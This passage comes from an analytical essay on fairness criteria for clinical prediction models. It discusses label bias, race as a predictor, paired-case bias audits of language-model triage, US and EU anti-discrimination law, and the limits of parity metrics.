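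The records would then show no false positives among these patients, because every patient predicted to die did die. But 60% of the patients would have survived with full treatment. If the hospital mainly served one racial group, an audit might report that the model made fewer errors for that group than for any other.

Successful treatment has the opposite effect. In Neher and Wolfson's example, each patient whom doctors save after a correct warning counts as a false positive.

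### Whether to accept the status quo

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, classify fairness metrics by how they handle existing bias. "Bias preserving" metrics, such as equalised odds, take past outcomes as the standard. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) summarises them as requiring equal error rates against that standard. "Bias transforming" metrics do not treat existing bias as a neutral starting point. Demographic parity is an example because it compares decisions without using the label.

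Wachter and her colleagues illustrate the problem with school grades. When the pandemic prevented A-level exams in England in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict students' grades. It matched the results to each school's past performance, so strong students at schools with weak records got lower grades than they deserved. The algorithm reproduced historical patterns, as it was designed to do.

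They object partly on legal grounds, arguing that European Union non-discrimination law is meant to achieve substantive equality, which requires removing the obstacles that hold some groups back as well as applying the same rules to everyone. An organisation that uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions about individuals may therefore have to justify the resulting disparities, and they recommend bias-transforming metrics instead. They acknowledge that the law has not yet established a clear, general duty to take preventive action, and that scholars disagree about what such a duty should involve.

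Most available fairness metrics rely on labels. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 metrics in 42 papers, and 48 of those metrics compare performance against recorded outcomes. They consider these metrics justified if the outcomes fairly represent the population, but prefer label-free metrics if the outcomes may reflect inequities such as unequal access to care. *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) similarly regards bias-preserving measures as sufficient when developers can know the labels exactly or no historical bias exists.

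Demographic parity ignores the label, so even a perfect test violates it when true illness rates differ between groups. The advantage is that undiagnosed illness does not affect it. The clinic flags 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 whatever is in the records, so an auditor still has a reason to investigate the gap after the true positive rates have become falsely reassuring. But the auditor cannot tell from the gap whether 15% of group 2 is ill or only the recorded 9%. If 15% is ill, flagging 20% of group 2 to achieve parity would mean nine needless treatments for each needed one among the extra patients, compared with 29 if only 9% is ill.

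Matos and colleagues also discuss conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as their other illnesses. Comparing equally ill Black and White patients would probably have exposed the problem with the cost-based algorithm. But this comparison requires a good measure of illness, and unequal diagnosis can distort that measure too.

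As Heidari and colleagues argued, a label can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of a disabled borrower who struggles to repay a loan because employers discriminate against her. A lender might have reason to discount her default. A clinic has much less reason to discount illness caused by bad housing or dangerous work, because the patient needs treatment whatever made her ill. In medicine, the case for departing from the label is strongest when the label measures need inaccurately, and weak when it accurately shows that one group needs more care.

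### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

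| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting health instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those identified. It also identified patients with more illness in total, but fewer of the most expensive ones. A health system that mainly wants to save money might therefore still prefer to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that care management works mainly by preventing medical crises and does not reduce costs overall.

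The researchers also took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, predictors and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

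Doctors' judgement did much less than a better label would have done to raise the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random, at the same rates within each band of scores, would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9%.

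A count of chronic conditions is still an imperfect label because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If doctors overlook more illness in Black patients, the count understates the gap in illness between them and other patients. Blood test results and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who have been tested.

### Looking for the missing patients

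When the problem is undiagnosed illness, the clinic can offer the definitive test to a random sample of the patients it did not flag. Suppose it tests 300 of the 900 unflagged members of group 2 and finds 30 ill. That implies that about 90 of the 900 are ill and that the true positive rate is about 60/150, or 40%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is between about 34% and 48%, well below group 1's 60%.

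The clinic has to select patients for the test at random, because doctors who test only the patients who worry them will overlook the same people as before. Patients who decline the test may also differ from those who accept. The clinic could test more patients from groups in which it suspects missed illness, if it weights each result to correct for the patient's chance of selection.

Random follow-up mainly burdens the 270 well people in the sample. That burden is easy to justify for a blood test but much harder for a biopsy. Random follow-up also would not have helped with the care management algorithm, whose cost records were already complete, and it cannot show whether a patient who died after doctors withdrew treatment would otherwise have lived.

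A clinic that cannot test more patients can still calculate how many missing diagnoses would change its conclusion. In group 2, the clinic flagged 60 of the patients recorded as ill and missed 30. Ten more missed patients would reduce the true positive rate to 60/100, the same as in group 1. Since 870 unflagged members of group 2 appear to be well, an undetected illness rate of just over 1% among them would erase the group's apparent advantage. Kusner and Loftus recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis when researchers cannot observe a possible source of bias.

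### Cases that differ only in the patient's gender

Some audits don't need a recorded outcome. An auditor can give a model two descriptions of the same patient that differ only in a protected attribute and see whether the answer changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used this method on five language models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care.

They wrote short case descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department, including each patient's complaint, vital signs and medicines. The records contained no names, so they invented first names that suited each patient's gender and race. They then made a second version of each case with the opposite gender and a new name, which gave 9,346 pairs. Each model rated both versions on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need resuscitation to 5 for non-urgent cases.

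The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the model rated the woman less urgent, divided by the number in which it rated the man less urgent. A ratio above 1 means the model rated the woman less urgent more often than the man.

| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Ratio | Pairs with different ratings when name, age and gender were hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
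| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews had decided in advance that a rate above 5% would indicate more than random variation, and all five models exceeded it. They also gave Gemini-3-Flash 500 cases twice without changing anything, and its rating changed in only 0.4% of them.

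The last column, however, shows results with name, age and gender hidden. The two versions of a case should then have been identical, yet three of the models still rated them differently about as often as before, or more often. Much of these models' inconsistency was therefore probably unrelated to gender. When Young and Matthews replaced only the name, using another of the same gender and race, Gemini-3-Flash's rating still changed in 18.5% of cases.

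The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias, because random inconsistency should affect women and men equally. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man less urgent in about 4%. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. When the descriptions left out name, age and gender, its overall ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00.

DeepSeek-V3.1 would have passed a calibration check. Young and Matthews compared how often women and men at each urgency level were admitted to hospital, died or were transferred, and the rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at those outcomes would have missed the pattern in the paired cases.

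The study used written descriptions, whereas a triage nurse also sees how a patient looks, moves and breathes. All the cases came from one hospital, and the five models are older or smaller than today's leading ones. A changed rating does not show which of the two answers was right, and for some complaints a patient's sex may be medically relevant.

Testing a model on paired cases can show whether it responds to a protected attribute, but not whether it predicts the wrong outcome. The care management algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. The algorithm would have passed the test even though it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

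## Treating patients differently by race, sex or age to reach equality

The care management algorithm produced a racial gap without using race, whereas Hardt and colleagues' method for closing a gap in error rates usually requires each patient's group at the moment of decision. Under the clinic's equalised-odds rule, a patient in group 2 with a score of 0.6 is certain to be treated, while a patient in group 1 with the same score has a 69% chance. If the groups are races, a doctor who follows the rule must turn away some patients whom she would treat if they were of another race.

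A developer can penalise unequal error rates during training and leave race, sex or age out of the finished model's inputs. The model may still treat groups differently, in a way that is harder to see, because training can narrow the gap in error rates by changing the weight of features that correlate with group membership. This shifts one group's scores relative to the other's.

### Equal risk, unequal treatment

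Suppose two patients, one from each group, both score 0.6. As far as the clinic can tell, they are equally likely to be ill and would gain equally from treatment. If the lottery does not select the patient from group 1, the clinic turns her away because its score misses too many ill people in group 2. She did not cause those misses, and turning her away usually helps no one in group 2, since the rule turns away 62 high scorers in group 1 and treats only 21 more patients in group 2.

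The score is less informative about group 2, so a common threshold leaves 90 of its 150 ill members untreated, and they did not cause the problem either. Until somebody develops a better test, the clinic's uncertainty will harm some patients, and a defender of the rule can argue that one group should not bear most of that harm.

This defence is stronger when treatment is scarce, because a place the clinic withholds from someone in group 1 then goes to someone in group 2. When there is enough treatment for everyone, separate thresholds only add needless treatment in one group or missed illness in the other.

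Paulus and Kent trace the disagreement to two principles in anti-discrimination law. Anticlassification protects individuals from biased decisions, while antisubordination aims to end inequality of status between groups. A hospital that follows anticlassification will keep race and its proxies out of its model. Since almost any variable can correlate with race, Paulus and Kent would admit only well-established causes of the outcome as inputs, which rules out most "black box" models. Under antisubordination, a hospital will look at the model's results and may set separate thresholds for different groups, but there is no agreed standard for how much inequality is too much.

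### Two uses of a patient's group

A clinic can use group membership as a predictor, to make its risk estimates accurate. It can also use group membership to set different treatment thresholds, so that it treats people in one group at a lower estimated risk than people in the other. People who argue about race in medicine often confuse these two uses.

Suppose 100 patients from each group arrive with the same mild symptom, and 40 in group 1 and 10 in group 2 have the disease. A model that ignores the group gives all 200 a score of 0.25, which is below the clinic's threshold of 0.3, so the clinic treats nobody. A model that uses the group gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, and the clinic treats the 100 patients in group 1. Patients with the same symptom now get different care, but the threshold is still 0.3 for everyone. The patients in group 2 lose nothing, because at a risk of 10% the treatment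 would do them more harm than good on average.

With these accurate scores, the clinic finds all 40 ill patients in group 1 and none of the 10 in group 2. To equalise the true positive rates, it could lower group 2's threshold so that those 10 are treated too, but it would then also treat 90 patients who don't need it. Its estimate of each patient's risk would not change, but it would apply a different standard to each group.

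A hospital that uses different cut-offs for a blood test in two groups may be correcting for a difference in the risk that the same reading indicates, or it may be applying different standards. An auditor can find out which by estimating the actual risk of patients at each cut-off. Screening ages raise the same question. Chakradeo and colleagues cite American research suggesting that breast screening should start ten years earlier for Black patients than for White patients to achieve similar detection rates. Different starting ages may therefore apply the same standard of risk to both groups.

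Paulus and Kent support using race as a predictor when doctor and patient both want an accurate estimate, such as when deciding whether to prescribe a statin. A model without race mostly reflects the patterns of the majority, so its errors often affect minority patients most. Paulus and Kent reject using race in "polar" decisions, where everyone wants the same result, such as a loan. They argue that a lender who already knows an applicant's income, assets and credit history should not add race, even if it would improve predictions, and that similar principles presumably apply to rationed health care.

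These cases can be hard to separate, as in kidney medicine. Older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood result. Doctors use such estimates both to choose drug doses, where accuracy helps the patient, and to prioritise people for transplants, where a higher estimate can delay when a Black patient joins the list.

People usually object less to using sex or age in clinical prediction than to using race. SCORE2, which estimates cardiovascular risk in Europe, has separate versions for women and men. Differences between the sexes often have a known biological basis, whereas race is a social category that may stand in for income, housing or the quality of care. Age differs from both because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age group.

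### Race in a model of cancer recurrence

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of including race as a predictor in a clinical model. They studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for stage I to III colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, which could help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient.

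One model left out race and ethnicity, while a second included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. Both used a threshold of 5%, which the researchers set low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. At that threshold, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 patients monitored needlessly. The false negative rate is the share of patients with a recurrence whom the model did not flag.

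| Group | Patients | Recurrence within three years | False negative rate without race | False negative rate with race | False positive rate without race | False positive rate with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 490 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Black | 554 | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 937 | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
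| White | 2,249 | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |

The clearest improvement was in calibration for Black patients, measured by the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly. Without race, the slope was 1.00 for all patients together but 1.51 for Black patients, meaning the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones in that group. With race, the slope for Black patients was 1.09.

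Adding race narrowed the gap in false negative rates between the best and worst groups only from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, and the uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the change. The gap in false positive rates tripled, from 5.6 to 17.8 points. Judging by the recurrence rates, the model with race missed roughly ten fewer recurrences among Asian, Black and Hispanic patients combined and roughly ten more among White patients, so the total number missed did not fall.

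The changes in net benefit were also mixed. It rose from 65.7% to 67.5% of the maximum for Asian patients and from 65.2% to 66.2% for Hispanic patients, but fell from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients and from 62.7% to 60.4% for White patients. Extra information cannot lower net benefit if a model estimates every risk correctly, so the losses must come from estimation error or chance. Only about 75 Black patients had a recurrence. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have achieved 67.5%, better than either model.

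Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each group. With a 5% threshold for everyone, the false negative rates ranged only from 8.3% to 9.5%, which is close to equal opportunity. But the false positive rate was 61.6% for White patients and 85.7% for Hispanic patients, and the AUC for Hispanic patients fell from 0.72 to 0.68. The researchers think the groups were probably too small for separate models to help.

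They conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. The evidence supports this for calibration among Black patients, but does not show that using race as a predictor brings a model closer to equalised odds. Their study also illustrates a practical difficulty with using race. They excluded patients recorded as "multiracial or other" because there were too few, so the model that uses race has no value to apply to such patients.

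### Calculators that dropped race

A calculator introduced in 2007 estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It used age, the reason for the earlier caesarean and other factors, and gave lower estimates for women identified as African American or Hispanic. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, reliance on it steered non-White women disproportionately towards another caesarean, although vaginal birth generally means faster recovery and fewer complications in later pregnancies. The lower estimates probably reflected differences in income, education and insurance. The calculator's developers removed race from it in 2021.

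Calibration alone could not have settled whether to keep race in this calculator. If non-White women did have lower success rates, a version without race might overstate the chances of some of them, and more of them might go through labour only to need surgery. But if the rates were lower because of worse care, the calculator treated a failing of the health system as a trait of the patient. Doctors who then recommended surgery had less reason to find out what was wrong with the care.

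In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which estimate cardiovascular risk without using race but have separate versions for women and men. The equations they were designed to replace had separate models for White and African American patients. Paulus and Kent explain that developers split those models by race because the earlier Framingham score performed poorly in ethnic minorities.

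Diao and colleagues projected in 2024 that, if treatment thresholds stayed the same, switching to PREVENT would reduce the number of American adults who take or qualify for statins by about 14 million, and the number who take or qualify for blood pressure drugs by about 2.6 million. The changes would affect twice as many men as women, and a larger share of Black adults than of White adults. Over ten years, they could lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes.

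Removing race accounts for only part of this, because PREVENT gives lower risks to people of all races. If its estimates are accurate, the people who lose eligibility were already below the guideline's threshold, and the projected heart attacks are a reason to consider a lower threshold for everyone. If it underestimates risk more for Black patients than for others, the same threshold has become stricter for them. Checking calibration by race would distinguish these possibilities, so a health system that removes race from an equation still needs to record patients' race.

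### The dispute over race in clinical equations

Opponents of using race in clinical equations worry that it makes the effects of inequality look like biology. Chakradeo and colleagues argue that algorithms can hide and legitimise social disadvantage in this way. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, add that information about race in health records may be missing or incorrect. They favour approaches that address the conditions behind unequal health, such as racism and underinvestment. They also describe Encoding Equity, an initiative of American medical societies that looks for inappropriate uses of race in models and guidelines and supports redesigning those tools.

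Supporters of including race reply that removing it from a model does not remove the difference in risk. Khor and colleagues cite evidence that a kidney formula without race underestimated kidney function to different degrees in Black and White patients. Leaving race out also made racial differences in the risk of kidney failure look smaller, which could divert attention from them. But Khor and colleagues call including race a short-term solution that does not address the causes of unequal recurrence.

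Both sides agree that using measured causes would be better than using race. Researchers have already replaced race in some models, including ones for kidney function and urinary tract infection, without losing accuracy in any subgroup. The two sides disagree about what to do until such replacements exist. When doctor and patient both want an accurate estimate for a decision, the case for using race is strong if it clearly improves calibration in large samples. Khor and colleagues' results suggest that this condition is hard to meet, since the benefit was uncertain even in a cohort of more than 4,000 patients.

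Kulkarni and Visweswaran also suggest that health systems limit how far a model may depart from demographic parity and equalised odds, and recalibrate any model that exceeds those limits. Recalibration would correct wrong risk estimates but would not generally equalise error rates. The clinic's score, for example, is already calibrated in both groups but violates both criteria.

### American law

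Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly extended this prohibition to clinical algorithms in its 2024 rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* that the rule applies to hospitals, other providers and insurers, and includes decision support tools that don't use AI.

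The relevant section, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile), forbids discrimination through the use of such tools. It also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A hospital must therefore examine a model that includes race, as well as any rule that sets thresholds by race, but the section does not ban these inputs or require equal error rates. The duty to identify tools would have covered the care management algorithm, which used age and sex but not race. A tool that used none of the listed characteristics as inputs would fall outside that duty but would still be subject to the general prohibition.

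These duties took effect in May 2025. The American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that changed priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made the department's enforcement plans less clear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force, which includes the section on decision support tools. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule against discrimination by race, age and disability, and against the forms of sex discrimination that the rule still covers after the judgment.

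HHS's July 2026 amendment to its Title VI regulations matters more for thresholds that depend on race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The old regulations also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose, but HHS now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination. The head of its civil rights office said it would not pressure doctors or hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

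According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, the amendment also deleted a provision that had let organisations give special consideration to race when a group was not adequately served. A hospital that set separate thresholds for Black and White patients to equalise their true positive rates might once have cited that provision, but it would now run a serious risk of a complaint of intentional discrimination. Using race as a predictor is easier to defend because the hospital can argue that it applies the same standard of risk to everyone, but that argument also depends on treating race as medically relevant.

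LeadingAge notes that the amendment is limited to Title VI, so it does not alter the 2024 rule or the law on sex and age. Hospitals still have a reason to compare error rates by race, because HHS will consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence when it investigates intentional discrimination.

### European law

The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to health care. It prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin, and provides no general defence for it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

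Using one threshold for all patients might be indirect discrimination if error rates differ by ethnicity, but a hospital could defend it on medical grounds. Separate thresholds by ethnicity look more like direct discrimination against the patients who face the stricter one. The directive lets member states adopt "positive action" to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnicity, but a hospital could not assume that this covers a threshold it had chosen itself. This makes it harder to follow Wachter and colleagues' recommendation to use metrics that change the status quo, since a hospital may be unable to meet such a metric without treating individuals differently by ethnicity.

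The preamble to a 2004 EU directive on goods and services states that differences in health care resulting from physical differences between women and men are not discrimination, because the patients' situations are not comparable. Statistical accuracy alone is a weaker defence. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use accurate risk data to charge women and men different premiums. No comparable directive covers age discrimination in health care, so whether patients may be treated differently by age depends largely on national law.

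The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A developer can use ethnicity to check a model's error rates, but this permission does not entitle a hospital to use a patient's ethnicity to set their threshold.

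## Can any parity criterion settle whether a clinical model is fair?

A developer who knows patients' ethnicity can calculate a model's error rates for each ethnic group, but the calculation does not explain why the rates differ. The cause might be a biological difference in risk, a doctor's prejudice or a long journey to the nearest hospital. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*, argue that this uncertainty limits what statistical fairness criteria can achieve in health care. We can set out their argument in four premises:

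1. Differences in health between groups come from a mixture of biology, prejudice and unequal access to care.
2. For any particular prediction, it is hard to tell how much each cause contributes, and so which differences a model should use and which it should correct.
3. A fairness correction assumes that the effect of bias is measurable. If that assumption is wrong, the corrected predictions may misstate patients' real risks.
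4. Developers and doctors may mistake fair-looking predictions for fair outcomes, and so overlook harm that appears only later.

Conclusion: metrics calculated from a model's outputs cannot by themselves establish that it is fair, so developers also need ethical analysis.

McCradden and colleagues consider fairness metrics valuable for highlighting inequalities in health, but they argue against treating a model as objective just because it satisfies one.

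### What data can reveal about causes

Differences between groups have mixed causes. When the calculator for births after a caesarean gave lower estimates to non-White women, the difference probably reflected income, education and insurance. But a model should keep some differences. In *What is Fair?*, Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) note that multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men, and that forcing a model to flag groups equally often may stop it from learning a genuine association.

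Separating the causes is hard but sometimes possible. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' costs with their laboratory results and showed that Black patients' lower spending did not mean better health. They could not have shown this from the algorithm's scores and cost labels alone.

Predictions, labels and group membership are not always enough to determine whether a model is fair. Hardt and colleagues proved this with an example of two imaginary lenders, in the paper that proposed equalised odds.

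One lender has a measure of applicants' finances. Among people who repay, the measure has the same distribution in every racial group, and the same is true among people who default. Because repayment rates differ by race, the lender can predict repayment better by adding race, or a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The other lender uses only wealth. Wealth differs between racial groups, but people with the same wealth are equally likely to repay, whatever their race.

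Hardt and colleagues think that a lender that adds race looks like it is profiling, whereas one that uses wealth alone does not seem to discriminate directly. Yet the two lenders' records can be statistically identical.

### Two hospitals with identical statistics

For a medical version, suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 patients from group 1 and 1,000 from group 2, all with suspected disease. Both hospitals treat everyone whose risk score is above 0.3, and their records are the same.

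| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 400, of whom 300 ill | None |
| 0.50 | 200, of whom 100 ill | 300, of whom 150 ill |
| 0.25 | 400, of whom 100 ill | 200, of whom 50 ill |
| 0.10 | None | 500, of whom 50 ill |

The northern hospital calculates its score from a blood test and the patient's group. In both groups, 60% of ill patients test positive, 20% borderline and 20% negative, while 20% of well patients test positive, 20% borderline and 60% negative. Illness is more common in group 1, for reasons the hospital has not measured, so the hospital gives patients in group 1 a higher score for the same test result. Patients with a borderline result score 0.50 and are treated if they are in group 1, but score 0.25 and are not treated if they are in group 2.

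The southern hospital bases the score on how much harmful dust the patient has breathed at work, and ignores both the blood test and the patient's group. Exposure has four levels, with risks of 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%, and each level carries the same risk in both groups. Members of group 1 have higher scores because more of them have done dangerous jobs.

Both hospitals have a true positive rate of 80% in group 1 and 60% in group 2, and false positive rates of 40% and 20%, so they violate equalised odds to the same extent. Their scores are equally well calibrated, and each group has the same predictive values, AUC and net benefit at both hospitals. No test that uses only scores, labels and groups can distinguish the hospitals.

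The least harmful way to equalise the odds also produces the same statistics at both hospitals, but it changes how each one uses group membership. Each hospital would start treating members of group 2 who score 0.25. This would add 50 ill and 150 well patients and would not affect group 1. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. The northern hospital would treat everyone with a positive or borderline blood test, so it would stop using group membership. The southern hospital would have to start using it. It would treat members of group 2 whose exposure carries a 25% risk, but not members of group 1 with the same exposure and the same risk. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

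### Why the distributions match

Hardt and colleagues' own construction uses continuous scores. Let the group A and the outcome Y each be −1 or 1, with the two groups equally large, and let

Pr(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)).

This gives one group a base rate of 88% and the other a base rate of 12%. In the scenario that uses group membership, the feature X₂ is Y plus random noise from a standard bell curve. Bayes' theorem then gives

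Pr(Y = y | X₂ = x, A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2y(x + a))).

The probability depends only on the sum x + a, so the best possible score is R* = X₂ + A. In group a, this score follows a mixture of two bell curves, centred on a + 1 for people with the outcome and a − 1 for people without it.

For the scenario that uses wealth, Hardt and colleagues give wealth, X₃, exactly that mixture in each group. They then let the outcome depend on wealth alone:

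Pr(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2yx)).

The best score is now R* = X₃. The sizes of the groups, the distribution of scores within each group, and the chance of the outcome at each score together determine the joint distribution of group, score and outcome. All three are the same in both scenarios, so the joint distribution is too. The best score that satisfies equalised odds is R* − A in both, so comparing it as well does not distinguish the scenarios.

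Even a dataset that contains every feature may not show which causal story is true, because the same numbers can fit both. At the hospitals, choosing between them would take medical knowledge. Doctors know that patients breathed the dust before they fell ill and that the disease changed their blood afterwards.

The theorem shows that parity criteria cannot distinguish the two cases. To conclude that they cannot settle fairness, we must also believe that the cases differ morally. Someone who thinks fairness is only a matter of equal error rates would call both hospitals equally unfair. That is hard to accept, because their patients would have different complaints. Members of group 2 could ask the northern hospital why they get less care for the same blood result. They would not have this complaint at the southern hospital, but members of group 1 there might ask why their employers exposed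 them to dust.

Profiling is also easier to defend in medicine than in lending, because an accurate estimate can help the patient. If so, both hospitals might be acting fairly while failing equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues accept this possibility, writing that satisfying their criterion "should not be considered a conclusive proof of fairness" and that violations "are not meant to be a proof of unfairness". In their view, nobody can resolve fairness concerns without investigating the particular field in depth.

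### Corrections, predictions and outcomes

Equalised odds requires only equal error rates, so fairness corrections do not always depend on an estimate of how much bias has affected anyone's health. But this makes equalised odds a poor remedy for prejudice. In our original clinic, the rule would treat 138 of the 200 high scorers in group 1 whether discrimination explained all of the difference in illness between the groups or none of it.

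Whether a correction misstates patients' risks depends on the method. In Pfohl and colleagues' study of statins, strong penalties during training moved everyone's score towards the average. Changing only the thresholds leaves the scores intact, so a doctor can still see each patient's estimated risk, although the decision may no longer suit that risk. McCradden and colleagues add that a corrected model will usually appear less accurate, because developers test it against events that happened. The apparent loss of accuracy counts against the correction if the label is sound, but if the label is cost, a model that departs from it may better reflect what patients need.

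There is little direct evidence for the warning that people may mistake fair predictions for fair outcomes. Nigam Shah, a co-author of the statin study, makes a similar point in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*. He says people often assume that correcting errors in a model's estimates will also correct who benefits, which "might be wishful thinking".

Equally accurate predictions may not lead to equal outcomes. Gao and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of rural emergency departments in Canada have their own CT scanner, so a model that reads scans equally well for every group could still widen the gap in outcomes between urban and rural patients.

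The two hospitals are enough to support the conclusion that output metrics are insufficient. The claim that ethical analysis can supply what is missing is a separate one. Neither ethicists nor statisticians can infer causes from a table of error rates. But ethicists can question choices assumed in the table, such as which outcome the model predicts and what happens to a patient after the model flags them.

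Chakradeo and colleagues worked with three clinicians and three patients who have type 2 diabetes to write questions for healthcare professionals to ask about an algorithm, including who developed it, whether patients wanted it and what might result from using it. They then applied the questions to scores that track Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis in children. Clinical researchers had developed these scores without involving patients. Fatigue matters a great deal to patients and is common even in the "mild" category, but clinicians often ignore it. A score could have the same error rates in every group and still omit what its patients most want treated.

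The same questions raised a concern about Danish charts of fetal growth, which use Scandinavian data as the standard. Some babies of Southeast Asian descent are naturally smaller, so doctors may wrongly classify them as too small and order unnecessary tests. Comparing false positive rates could detect this problem, but only if someone first established which small babies were healthy.

### Conflicting claims on scarce care

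Paulus and Kent reach a similar conclusion from the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. No imperfect model can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ, so if fair decisions are possible at all, they must sometimes violate one of the two. Unequal results can therefore come from fair decisions as well as unfair ones. This shows that fairness cannot require both criteria, but not which one to give up, so a defender of equalised odds can reply that calibration is the dispensable one.

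Their distinction between polar and non-polar predictions rests on the idea that justice is about settling claims that may conflict. They therefore hold that questions of fairness arise when a hospital rations care, while an unbiased model is enough when doctor and patient share a goal.

If they are right, error rates cannot settle whether a clinical model is fair, even when everyone agrees on what causes the errors. A table of errors by group for an estimate of kidney function would be the same whether doctors used the estimate to set drug doses or to prioritise patients for transplants, but patients' interests conflict only in the transplant case.

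No formula can determine how large a difference between groups is tolerable when care is rationed, so Paulus and Kent want patients, clinicians, developers, insurers, and legal and ethical experts to help decide.

A fair procedure is valuable here because people can agree about all the facts and still disagree about what justice requires. A hospital can publish its reasons for choosing a threshold, let those affected object, and revise the decision when they raise a good point. However, it could hardly hold a full consultation for every model, and patients may struggle to assess technical choices. If the hospital leaves those choices to developers, the developers' view of fairness will prevail by default.

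### Need and the final decision

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, look for the standard that parity criteria lack. Among statistical measures, they prefer Hellman's comparison of false positives with false negatives. They interpret it as a requirement to share the harms of error fairly, which doesn't have to mean identical rates. But they acknowledge that it is purely formal. It doesn't specify which groups a hospital should compare, and the hospital could satisfy it by making one group worse off.

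To show why the choice of groups matters, they imagine a diagnostic algorithm that is less accurate for people who play golf. This would be a flaw, but probably not a moral wrong, because playing golf does not have the moral significance of race or gender, even though the gap in accuracy could be the same size.

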